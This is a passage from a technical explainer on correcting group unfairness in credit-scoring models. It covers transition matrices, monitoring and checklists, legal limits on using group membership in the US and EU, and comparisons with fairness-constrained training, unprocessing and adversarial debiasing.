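A matrix can stop working when the applicants change or the developer retrains the model. Suppose better data raise group 2's true positive rate in the running example from 48% to 54%. If the lender keeps the old matrix, group 1 stays at 48%, and the correction creates a 6-point gap in the other direction. The lender should solve for a new matrix after every retraining. Nandy and colleagues also suggest updating their equal opportunity rule between retrainings, because users' behavior changes.

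Narla monitors slower changes with a cumulative sum, which catches a persistent problem that might look minor in any single month. At each check, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11, and it raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 each time, so the alert comes at the fourth check.

In a simulated test, the monitor flagged nine of the 21 corrected models almost immediately, because they had never met the limit of 0.1. It flagged another five within eight steps of a gradual shift and never flagged the remaining seven. One of those seven reached a gap of nearly 0.13 before the simulation ended. Narla hasn't tested the monitor on real drift.

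Small samples can cause false alarms. If 50 people from each group apply each month and the lender accepts half of them, a gap above 21 points, which is enough to trigger an alert, will occur by chance about once every 28 months. The lender can measure the gap over longer periods or set the alert limits according to the number of applicants.

Demographic parity is easy to monitor because the lender knows its decisions at once. Equalized odds depends on repayment, which may take years to observe. Until then, the lender can compare the share of each group in each old bin with the shares used to solve for the matrix. A large change is a reason to investigate, though stable shares don't prove that equalized odds still holds.

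### Checklist

Before launch:

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Compare the original gap with its sampling error | The gap could be chance, so a correction may create one |
| Add up each row and the total number of people | A row doesn't sum to 1, or the total changes |
| Apply the matrix to the records used to solve for it | The average gap exceeds the tolerance, so the solver or a constraint is wrong |
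| Apply it to held-out records | The gap is much larger than before, which suggests overfitting |
| Simulate many sets of random draws | The gap is acceptable on average but often too large in a single set |
| Solve again on resampled records | The probabilities change widely, so some bins have too few people |
| Compare error and acceptance rates within each group, before and after | The gap shrinks while errors rise in every group, or acceptances exceed capacity |
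| Count changed scores by group and outcome | The remap changes almost nothing, or moves far more people than expected |
| Check group labels on a subsample | Mistakes are more common among accepted or refused people with the same group and outcome |
| Score the same people twice | Their results differ, so the seed or stored draw isn't working |

After launch:

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
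| Compare each group's old-bin shares with the original counts | The shares have moved by more than sampling error |
| Track the gap in acceptance rates over time | A small excess persists from month to month |
| Measure equalized odds as outcomes arrive | The gap exceeds both the tolerance and sampling error |
| Test the old matrix on every retrained model | A gap returns or changes direction |
| Compare final decisions with the new scores | Staff overrule the score more often for one group |

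## When group membership may not be used

To apply a transition matrix, a lender has to know each applicant's group when it changes their score. The law sometimes forbids using group membership this way, even when the change would help a disadvantaged group. A lender may be allowed to measure a gap between groups, or to use group data while building a model, but not to change one person's score because of their group.

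### Percentile scores in US job referrals

The closest precedent comes from the US Employment Service, which helps state offices refer job seekers to employers. In the 1980s many state offices ranked applicants by the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB). Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants on this test, and Hispanic applicants averaged about half a standard deviation below. According to Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (1994), the Service feared that these gaps would deter employers from using the test. It therefore converted each raw score to a percentile within one of three groups: black, Hispanic and other. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 became 79 for a black applicant, 62 for a Hispanic applicant and 38 for anyone else. This is the quantile-matching rule for demographic parity, with the percentile as the new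 score.

The Justice Department regarded the practice as racial discrimination and threatened to sue. In 1986 the two sides agreed to stop expanding it until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

The committee came down in favor of adjusting scores. Its argument, in the National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of the 1989 report, starts from the test's errors. The GATB's correlation with supervisors' ratings of job performance was only about 0.3, so it screened out many people who would have done well, and more of them came from groups with low average scores. One study tested 136 carpenters who were already in work:

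| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Good workers among those who passed | 60 of 69 (87%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |

The test was unfair to black carpenters under equalized odds but favored them under predictive rate parity. The committee recognized the conflict between the two standards more than 25 years before the dispute over COMPAS.

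The committee thought that the errors of a weak test should not fall disproportionately on groups already burdened by discrimination, and that preventing this would only slightly reduce how well scores predicted performance. In a model based on 72 studies, referring the top 20% of majority applicants by raw score meant referring only 4% of minority applicants. Using percentiles within each group raised the minority figure to 20% and lowered the correlation between score and performance from 0.22 to 0.20. If the test overpredicts minority workers' performance, as some of the data suggested, the correlation falls more, from 0.23 to 0.18.

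The committee also described an adjustment aimed at equalized odds. Let m be the gap between the groups' average test scores, in standard deviations, and r the correlation between test and performance. If a given test score predicts the same performance in both groups, the gap in average performance is rm. Among people who perform equally well, the remaining test gap is m − r × rm = (1 − r²)m, so the adjustment adds that amount to every minority score. With r = 0.3, it closes 91% of the gap, almost as much as within-group percentiles do, while with r = 1 no adjustment is needed.

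The committee was more critical of how the Service reported the scores. Employers saw a percentile without the applicant's group and could easily assume that equal percentiles meant equal test results. Nobody told applicants about the separate scales, and the committee called this deceptive. It proposed reporting the comparison group with each percentile, along with the applicant's chance of being a better-than-average worker. It also suggested referring everyone who qualified under either the raw or the adjusted ranking, so that nobody would lose a referral.

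Gottfredson sets out the case against adjusting scores by race and ethnicity. Critics accused the committee of presenting a political preference as a scientific finding. They also argued that the remedy didn't match the problem, because the test wrongly rejected low scorers of every race, while the adjustment raised the scores of all black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. Since offices referred the highest scorers first, the adjustment mostly helped the black and Hispanic applicants with higher raw scores. Critics added that the measured unfairness depends on the pass mark.

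The mismatch affects any correction by group, including a transition matrix, which equalizes rates without identifying the particular people the model misjudged. The point about the pass mark is weaker, because the performance-based adjustment aims to match whole score distributions and doesn't depend on a pass mark.

Congress sided with the critics. The sponsors of a civil rights bill, who were already denying that it would impose quotas, accepted a ban on score adjustments. Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, which became law on November 21, 1991, makes it unlawful to change anyone's result on an employment-related test, or to set different cutoffs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even to help a disadvantaged group. In an earlier example, an employer moved 100 people in group 2 up a bin to meet the four-fifths rule. That remap would be illegal if the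 groups were races or sexes and the score counted as an employment-related test.

Under the same Act, workers can challenge practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, known as disparate impact, which requires someone to measure the gap. Section 106 doesn't mention using group data to design a test. Illinois began doing this in 1985, after a legal settlement with the Golden Rule Insurance Company. Its licensing exams for insurance agents favored questions with the smallest gaps between black and white test takers, but everyone took the same exam with the same scoring. The National Academies' committee reported that this narrowed the gap only modestly and warned that it would make tests less predictive.

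### Credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, extended in 1976, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements it, also bars lenders from considering race, color, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless the law permits or requires it. Using separate matrices for black and white applicants would mean considering race. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age, provided it doesn't count being 62 or older against an applicant.

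The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) published a final rule amending Regulation B on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the rule removes the "effects test" and declares that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognize liability for disparate impact. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The regulation still bans treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Lenders therefore have less legal reason to narrow gaps between groups, but group-specific scores are no safer legally than before. Mortgage lenders also have to comply with the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in 2015.

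Special purpose credit programs used to offer a limited way around the ban by letting lenders design loans for groups with unmet credit needs. Under the new rule, for-profit lenders can no longer use certain protected characteristics to define such programs (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged the programs (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026).

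The rule may not survive in its present form. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such suit, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

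### The European Union

Since May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has prohibited processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and several other traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Sex and age are not on the list. Article 22 allows fewer exceptions for fully automated decisions with serious effects, which can use the listed data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

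The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, adds a narrow exception for correcting bias. Article 10(5) applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for hiring and for scoring individuals' credit. These providers may process special categories of personal data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

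This exception could cover measuring a gap or solving for a matrix. It is a poor fit for applying the matrix, because the lender needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the matrix is in use. Permission to process data also doesn't make unequal treatment lawful. In March 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of its high-risk rules. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them and extending the bias exception to other AI systems, so a developer should check which version is in force.

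| Use of group data | US hiring | US credit | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a gap | Disparate-impact claims depend on it | Lenders must ask about race and sex for most home loans, but generally may not ask for other consumer loans except to test their own compliance | Possible under the AI Act's exception |
| Training a model or solving for a matrix | Section 106 doesn't address it directly | No express permission, and a risk of claims of intentional discrimination | Possible under the same exception |
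| Altering a person's score | Banned for race, color, religion, sex and national origin | Banned for the same traits, with narrow exceptions | Needs another legal basis, and must comply with discrimination law |

### Replacing the group with a prediction

A lender that can't use an applicant's group at decision time could use group data to train a new model, as the next two sections describe. It could also keep its current model and estimate each applicant's group from their other features.

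Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, take the second approach. One model predicts the outcome and another predicts the group. For demographic parity in yes-or-no decisions, the lender approves an applicant with features x if

P(Y = 1 | x) ≥ Σ_g P(G = g | x) × t_g

where t_g is the cutoff for group g. Each applicant's cutoff is thus an average of the group cutoffs, weighted by predicted membership. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.6 for group 1 and 0.4 for group 2. An applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to group 1 needs a repayment probability of at least 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54. An applicant with a 30% chance needs only 0.46.

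The cutoffs come from a linear program much like the one for a transition matrix, but with a row of probabilities for each applicant instead of each bin. This step uses predicted groups and outcomes, so it doesn't require recorded ones. For equalized odds, the second model predicts group and outcome together. If both models are the best possible, no other rule based on the same features is more accurate at the same tolerance.

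Sampling error aside, the gap between groups is at most the tolerance plus the group model's multicalibration error. That error is zero if, among people with the same predicted outcome and the same predicted group probabilities, the share who belong to each group matches the prediction. The remapped scores can therefore be fair even when the group predictions for individuals are uncertain, as long as the probabilities are right on average.

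A vague group model makes decisions less accurate instead. Suppose the lender in the running example with 2,000 borrowers knows only an applicant's bin. Its best estimate of the chance that the applicant belongs to group 1 is 48% in the low bin, 41% in the middle bin and 66% in the high bin. The table shows the fewest wrong decisions the lender can make under each limit on the gap in approval rates.

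| Tolerance | Wrong decisions, group known | Wrong decisions, only the bin known |
|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 440 | 440 |
| 10 points | 475 | 550 |
| 5 points | 500 | 629 |
| 0 | 525 | 715 |

To reach exact parity without knowing the group, the lender has to approve everyone in the middle bin and only 82% of the high bin. Applicants in the high bin then have a worse chance of a loan than those in the middle bin, even though they are more likely to repay. The lender also makes only slightly fewer wrong decisions than the 750 it would make by refusing everyone. Xian and Zhao prove more generally that errors in the group model can reduce accuracy more as the tolerance tightens.

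In the experiments, calibrating the predictions often made the decisions fairer or more accurate, but not always. Models given the true group usually had smaller gaps. The guarantee also covers only the decisions the lender solved for. If the lender later changes its acceptance rate, it has to solve the problem again, whereas a remapped score can stay fair at every cutoff.

### Bias scores

In *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) start from the model's ordinary decisions and work out which ones to reverse. If group 1 has the higher approval rate, the bias score of an approved applicant is

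[P(G = 1 | x) / P(G = 1) − P(G = 2 | x) / P(G = 2)] / (2c − 1)

where c is the estimated probability that the decision is correct. For a refused applicant, the numerator changes sign. The lender reverses every decision whose bias score exceeds a threshold t. These are the decisions that do most to close the gap for each unit of accuracy lost.

Suppose the two groups are equally large and t = 10. An applicant with a 52% chance of repaying and a 70% chance of being in group 1 would normally get a loan. The numerator is 0.7/0.5 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.8 and the denominator is 0.04, so the bias score is 20, which is above t, and the lender refuses the loan. If the applicant's chance of repaying were 58%, the score would be 5 and the lender would still approve the loan. Xian and Zhao's cutoff of 0.54 gives the same two decisions, and the two rules are equivalent for demographic parity between two groups.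 For equalized odds, each applicant has two bias scores, and the lender reverses a decision when a weighted sum of them exceeds 1.

The methods differ more in how they choose the threshold. Chen and colleagues use a validation set with true group labels and pick the most accurate threshold that keeps the measured gap within the tolerance. Even a very bad group model then reduces only accuracy, and the gap on new applicants can exceed the tolerance only by sampling error. However, many consumer lenders in the US are not allowed to collect these labels, and mistakes in recorded groups would distort the measured gap.

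The sampling error can be large. On COMPAS, with 1,056 validation records, accuracy dropped sharply and the gaps on test data were well off their targets. In one task with celebrity photos, the target was an equalized odds gap of 1 percentage point between men and women. After the correction, the gap was 0.7 points on the validation data but 4.0 on the test data, where it had been 23.8.

Chen and colleagues also deliberately weakened the group model and found no noticeable harm. This was a mild test, because the weakened model still identified sex from a photo more than 95% of the time. A lender guessing race from financial records would be far less accurate.

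### Is a predicted group a proxy?

One objection to using predicted membership is that it is just a proxy for the group. Chen and colleagues show that their rule becomes a separate cutoff for each group when the features predict the group exactly, so the method comes closer to what section 106 forbids as the prediction improves.

The rule still treats two people with the same features alike, whatever their groups. Both papers prove that the most accurate fair rule that doesn't use the group has this form. A model trained under the same constraint would have to make essentially the same decisions to be as accurate, even if it never calculated anyone's likely group.

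That is a good reason to judge the two approaches by their results, but it may not persuade a court, since discrimination law also considers intent. The new commentary on Regulation B, which Hinshaw's *The CFPB’s Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* quotes in its proposed form, allows lenders to use "facially neutral" practices, with an exception. A formula that estimates an applicant's race to relax their cutoff is hard to describe as neutral. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in August 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait are themselves sensitive, so an estimated ethnicity probably needs the same legal basis as a recorded one.

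Using predicted membership also sometimes helps the wrong people. A member of group 2 whose features resemble group 1's, and who is therefore given a 70% chance of belonging to group 1, faces a cutoff of 0.54 instead of 0.4. A member of group 1 who is given a 70% chance of belonging to group 2 faces a cutoff of 0.46 instead of 0.6.

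## Comparison with fairness penalties in training

A lender that can retrain its model can build the fairness criterion into training instead of remapping the finished score. Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest prediction loss, which measures how far its scores are from the outcomes. With a fairness penalty, training minimizes

prediction loss + λ × disparity

The disparity is a number that grows with the gap between groups. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much extra prediction loss is acceptable for a smaller gap. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training.

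### How one penalty works

*FINDR* (Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook, 2026) uses such a penalty in a model that predicts loan defaults. It measures disparity with the Wasserstein distance introduced earlier, which is the average gap between the groups' scores at the same percentile. For equalized odds, the penalty adds the distance between the scores of the groups' repayers to the distance between the scores of their defaulters.

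In the running example with 2,000 borrowers and scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the distance between the two groups' repayers is 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.042. The distance between their defaulters is the same, so the disparity for equalized odds is 0.084.

Simpler penalties compare only the groups' average scores, and equal averages guarantee little about acceptance rates at any particular cutoff. A penalty on the acceptance rate is hard to use because training adjusts a model in many tiny steps, and the rate doesn't change until somebody's score crosses the cutoff. The Wasserstein distance changes with almost any change in the scores.

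The effect of λ is easiest to see for demographic parity when the prediction loss is squared error. Suppose the lender starts with calibrated scores for each group and training can change them freely. Training with a small λ then lowers every score in group 1 by λ and raises every score in group 2 by λ.

| λ | Group 1's scores | Group 2's scores | Distance | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14, 0.50, 0.86 | 0.05, 0.25, 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.1511 |
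| 0.02 | 0.12, 0.48, 0.84 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.1515 |
| 0.04 | 0.10, 0.46, 0.82 | 0.09, 0.29, 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.1527 |

Doubling λ from 0.02 to 0.04 doubles the reduction in distance but quadruples the extra error. Just above 0.04, the two groups' lowest scores become equal. If λ rises further, those scores stay equal while the others continue to converge.

Unlike a tolerance, λ doesn't specify how large the remaining gap will be, so the developer has to train a model for each of several values and measure the results. Medina-Olivares and colleagues tried values from 0 to 4 and trained each version ten times with different random seeds.

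In their simulations, the penalty also changed which information the score used. They generated 10,000 people with six features and gave the two groups different averages on one feature. As λ rose, the model's coefficient on that feature shrank towards zero, while the other coefficients changed relatively little. A transition matrix can't do this, because it only rearranges scores after the model has combined the features.

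Medina-Olivares and colleagues argue against corrections after training because lenders often change their cutoffs. This is a good objection to group-specific cutoffs, but not to a matrix that equalizes the whole score. Their own penalty gives a weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average distance.

### Training with a constraint

Constrained training is closely related to adding a fairness penalty. The developer sets a tolerance for disparity between groups, and the training algorithm searches for the most accurate model that meets it.

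*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* does this through a series of ordinary training problems. Each past case has one penalty for accepting the person and another for refusing them, and training minimizes the total penalty. If one round accepts too few of group 2's repayers, the next round raises the penalty for refusing them. Suppose the penalty is 1.5 for refusing a particular repayer and 0.2 for accepting them. This is equivalent to a positive case with a weight of 1.3, the difference between the two, so the method works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted cases.

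The final classifier selects at random among the classifiers from different training rounds, so the objection to lotteries that applies to a transition matrix can also apply to constrained training.

### Why adjusting the best possible score is optimal

Hardt and colleagues prove their optimality result, described earlier, by showing how a lender who knows only the best possible score and the applicant's group can imitate any other rule.

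Using only an applicant's score and group, a lender can imitate a rule that uses all of the applicant's features. For each applicant, the lender picks a random person with the same score and group and applies the rule to that person's features. Because the score is already the best estimate of repayment, the features contain no further information about repayment among people with the same score and group. The imitation therefore has the same error rates in each group as the original rule.

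The argument also applies when the other rule produces a whole score. With fine enough bins, a transition matrix applied to the best possible score can come arbitrarily close to any model trained under the same criterion.

Real scores are not the best possible, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the extra errors from using an imperfect one. Let d be the largest difference between the imperfect score and the best possible score in true or false positive rate, in any group and at any cutoff. The adjusted rule's error rate is at most 2√2 × d higher than the best fair rule's. With d = 0.01, that is at most 2.8 extra errors per 100 decisions. But the lender can't calculate d, because it doesn't know the best possible score.

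### When the model has discarded too much

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how badly adjustment can fail when the model is not close to the best. Their counterexample has one feature, two groups and two outcomes. In lending terms, it could look like this:

- Half of all applicants would repay.
- Group 1 contains 95% of the repayers and 5% of the defaulters, and everyone else is in group 2.
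- In both groups, 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have a good credit history.

Group membership predicts repayment slightly better than credit history does. A model trained only to minimize wrong decisions therefore approves everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 2, regardless of credit history. It is wrong 5% of the time.

A lender that tries to correct these decisions for equalized odds can only give all applicants the same chance of a loan, because everyone in a group has the same original decision. Half of its decisions will then be wrong.

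Training with the constraint would find a much better rule, which is to approve everyone with a good credit history. This rule accepts 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in each group. It satisfies equalized odds exactly, without a lottery, and is wrong only 10% of the time.

The failure depends on the model giving a yes or a no. If it gave probabilities, the lender would see these scores:

| | Good history | Bad history |
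|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Group 2 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

A cutoff of 0.9 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2 would then approve exactly the people with good histories. A developer who plans to remap a model's output should therefore ask for its probabilities rather than its decisions.

Probabilities don't always solve the problem, though. In another version of the example, the model is limited to one feature, and training selects group membership. The score then has only two values, one for each group, and no matrix can recover the missing credit history. The best adjusted predictor has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a one-feature model trained under the constraint.

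The example is extreme, because repayment rates of 95% and 5% are far apart and the model ignores nearly everything useful. A milder version of the problem could affect a scorecard with a handful of features. If the scorecard uses an applicant's neighborhood instead of their payment history, a matrix can weaken the neighborhood's influence but can't add the payment history.

Woodworth and colleagues still recommend adjustment, but after training with an approximate fairness constraint. They use one half of the data for training and the other half to find a randomized adjustment that reduces the remaining gap. They also prove that finding the best fair classifier directly is computationally intractable in general, so practical training methods have to approximate it.

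### When both routes reach the same optimum

For yes-or-no decisions, the best fair rule often has a simple form that a developer can obtain before, during or after training. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that for demographic parity and equal opportunity, the most accurate rule that keeps disparity within a given tolerance applies a separate cutoff to each group's best probability estimates. If many people score exactly at the cutoff, the rule may also need to choose among them at random.

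The developer can apply these cutoffs to a finished score or weight errors differently for each group during training. If approving a defaulter has a weight of 0.6 and refusing a repayer has a weight of 0.4, approval is the better choice only when the chance of repayment exceeds 60%, which is the same as a cutoff of 0.6. The developer can also change the numbers of repayers and defaulters from each group in the training data so that ordinary training produces the same decisions.

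With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the three routes are therefore equally accurate. In practice they differ because each must estimate the rule from limited data. Zeng and colleagues also prove that the accuracy lost to fairness is a convex function of the gap, so each further equal reduction in the gap loses at least as much accuracy as the one before.

A similar result holds for scores that set an amount, such as a credit limit. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (Fukuchi, 2025) considers models that predict a number and must satisfy demographic parity. The method trains an ordinary model for each group and then moves its predictions to a common distribution, much like the quantile-matching rule described earlier. Apart from constant factors, the worst-case error consists of the error of ordinary regression and the error in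 estimating how to move the predictions.

No fair method can avoid the ordinary regression error. If that error is the larger part of the total, as it often is for hard prediction problems, no method that builds fairness into training can improve faster than remapping as the data grow. The proof covers only demographic parity. It assumes that the developer doesn't know in advance how the groups differ, and that remapping never stretches or compresses the predictions too sharply.

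### A flawed comparison

Hsu and colleagues compared their transition matrices with one method that builds fairness into training, the modified logistic regression in *Fairness for Robust Log Loss Classification* (Rezaei, Fathony and colleagues, 2019). Among predictions that meet a fairness constraint, this method selects those that do best against the worst set of outcomes consistent with certain statistics of the training data.

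The solution is an ordinary logistic regression with limits on some of its probabilities. For demographic parity between two equally large groups, it might lower every probability above 0.8 in one group to 0.8 and raise every probability below 0.2 in the other to 0.2, with the limits chosen so that both groups have the same average probability. The method has a single best solution and produces scores without randomization, but it requires each person's group membership both in training and at decision time.

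Hsu and colleagues used it to predict which people had recently moved home in five western states. The gaps are for the worst bin.

| Test data | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive rate parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, no correction | 0.747 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Random forest with transition matrices | 0.747 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.099 |
| Rezaei and colleagues' method | 0.662 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.109 |

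The comparison is unfair because the transition matrices were applied to a random forest, while the rival method used logistic regression. A random forest combines hundreds of decision trees and can capture patterns that a logistic regression misses. Hsu and colleagues say that the rival method performed about as well as ordinary logistic regression, so the transition matrices' advantage of 0.085 in AUC mostly reflects the type of model rather than the correction. A fairer test would have applied transition matrices to an ordinary logistic regression.

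The fairness results are also doubtful. According to the text, the rival method had a smaller equalized odds gap than the random forest, but in the table its gap is slightly larger. The method was also designed to equalize average probabilities, which does not necessarily reduce the gap in the worst bin. The paper's results for the training data and the test data are identical in every number, including the standard deviations. At least one set must be a mistake, so the experiment provides very little evidence about whether training or remapping works better.

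### Unprocessing

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) gives a way to separate the effect of a correction from the quality of the underlying model. Suppose a model trained with a fairness constraint is 78% accurate with a gap of 3 percentage points between groups, while an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 15 points. The constrained model is fairer but less accurate, so neither is clearly better.

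Unprocessing removes the fairness correction. The developer takes the fairness-trained model's scores and chooses a cutoff for each group that maximizes accuracy, ignoring the gap. If accuracy rises only to 79%, the ordinary model has better scores. The developer can then adjust the ordinary model's cutoffs until its gap is also 3 points and compare the two models at the same level of fairness.

Cruz and Hardt tested 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 versions of each. The fairness methods included constrained training and methods that change the data before training. Ten of the eleven tests used five tasks based on the American Community Survey, each run first with four racial groups and then with only the two largest. The eleventh used a survey of medical spending. In total, they trained 11,000 models.

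In each test, they used separate validation data to pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing. They then adjusted its group cutoffs for equalized odds at many tolerances. In all 11 tests, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Solving for the cutoffs usually took a few seconds, while one form of constrained training took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

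This is the strongest evidence that a developer with good scores doesn't need to build fairness into training. It has several limits, however:

- In three of the five main tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing was itself trained with a fairness method. The extra training had found better scores, perhaps because it used more computing time.
- Two of the tests with two racial groups had original gaps below 1 percentage point, so there was almost nothing to correct.
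- All the data were in tables, where standard methods probably come close to the best possible score. The results may not carry over to images or text.
- The tests concerned yes-or-no decisions and not whole scores, so they didn't include transition matrices with many bins.

### Newer evidence

*Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) compares fairness corrections on differentially private synthetic data, which consists of artificial records generated with enough random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a real person. The noise can widen gaps between groups, so a correction may matter more. The comparison covers four datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, and three types of classifier.

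Corrections after training generally gave the best balance between fairness and accuracy, and were more stable as the amount of noise changed. Hardt and colleagues' two-bin method was one of the most reliable. Constrained training kept accuracy close to that of the uncorrected model but reduced the gaps less. Giving training records different weights reduced the gaps reliably but often lowered accuracy.

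Their setup also has a practical advantage for remapping, because any calculation that uses only the synthetic records, including solving for a transition matrix, keeps the original privacy guarantee. The guarantee would no longer cover the result if the developer used the real records to count people in each bin.

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) trained a neural network specifically to give good results when a developer later adjusts its cutoffs for demographic parity. Their method consistently beat the same kind of adjustment on an ordinary network and was competitive with methods that build fairness fully into training.

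The idea comes from the observation that when the developer relaxes the tolerance, some decisions made for parity can change back. If an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying was refused and is now approved, the chance of a correct decision rises from 30% to 70%. The method arranges the network's internal features so that more people are close to the boundary where decisions change first, which makes a small relaxation improve accuracy more.

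This doesn't contradict the theory. Nothing can improve on adjusting the best possible scores, so the ordinary networks' scores must have been imperfect. Like Woodworth and colleagues' counterexample, Sakata and Fukuchi's results support the view that changing the training can help when scores are poor. The developer can still adjust the output afterwards.

### Practical differences

| | Transition matrix | Penalty or constraint in training |
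|---|---|---|
| Access | Past scores and groups, plus outcomes for most criteria | Training data and the ability to retrain |
| Group at decision time | Necessary | Often unnecessary, but some methods require it |
| Changing the tolerance | Solve for a new matrix | Usually retrain the model |
| Control over the gap | Set directly | Set directly with a constraint, found by trial with a penalty |
| Random decisions | Usually, for equalized odds | Only with some methods |
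| Information the model ignored | Can't recover it | Can use it |

Remapping requires each applicant's group membership, so a lender may have to use a training penalty instead if the law forbids using it in scoring. In findr, for example, the penalty uses group membership during training, but the model can score a new applicant without knowing their group.

The need to retrain matters most when a model is large or its fairness target is likely to change. Sakata and Fukuchi describe a hypothetical company that launches a large language model and must meet a stricter fairness standard a few months later. Retraining the whole model to change one setting would be far too expensive. One alternative is to train a single network that takes the desired trade-off as an input, but it may need to be about twice as wide as separately trained networks to match their performance.

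Even when the fairness target stays the same, training gives less precise control over the gaps between groups. Cruz and Hardt found that models trained under fairness constraints varied widely in how well they met them, while adjusting the output gave gaps closer to the target. Allowing a small tolerance can also reduce the need for random decisions. In one of their examples, exact equalized odds required such decisions, but a tolerance of 5 percentage points allowed a fixed cutoff for each group.

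Hsu and colleagues, who value the readable rows of a matrix, add that it is hard to know how a penalty will change someone's score. This is true before retraining, but afterwards the lender can score the same applicant with the old and new models and compare the results. This shows how much the score changed but not why, since retraining may have altered every part of the model. With a matrix, the lender can say which rule changed the score, although it may have to admit that the outcome depended on a random draw.

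A developer who can retrain the model can try both approaches. They can train ordinary and fairness-constrained models, unprocess them all, and keep the one with the most accurate scores on validation data. If the whole score has to meet the criterion, they can then use that model's scores to solve for transition matrices.

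## Comparison with adversarial debiasing

Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed penalty in training with a second model. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor to produce the score and, alongside it, an adversary to predict each person's group from that score. If the adversary predicts better with the score than without it, the score carries information about the group, and training changes the predictor to remove that information.

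The choice of criterion determines what the adversary gets to see:

- for demographic parity, the score alone
- for equalized odds, the score and the true outcome
- for equal opportunity, the score, but only for people with positive outcomes

The outcome matters because it helps predict the group. In the running example with 2,000 borrowers, two thirds of repayers belong to group 1. An adversary that is given the outcome can predict the group better only if the score carries additional information about it, which equalized odds forbids.

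### The update rule

In each round, the predictor scores a batch of past cases and the adversary predicts each case's group. Training then updates the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss, and updates the predictor's weights to lower the predictor's loss and raise the adversary's.

Let g be the gradient of the predictor's loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. A gradient lists how fast a loss rises as each weight increases, so ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction. Here the predictor's weights change by

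−η × (g − proj_h g − αh)

where η is a small step size and α sets how hard the predictor works against the adversary. The middle term, proj_h g, is the part of g that points along h, or (g·h / |h|²) × h.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, g = (3, 4), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. Lowering the first weight would reduce both the predictor's loss and the adversary's. The projection is (3, 0), so the bracket is (−1, 4) and the weights change by (η, −4η). The adversary's loss rises by about η and the predictor's falls by about 13η.

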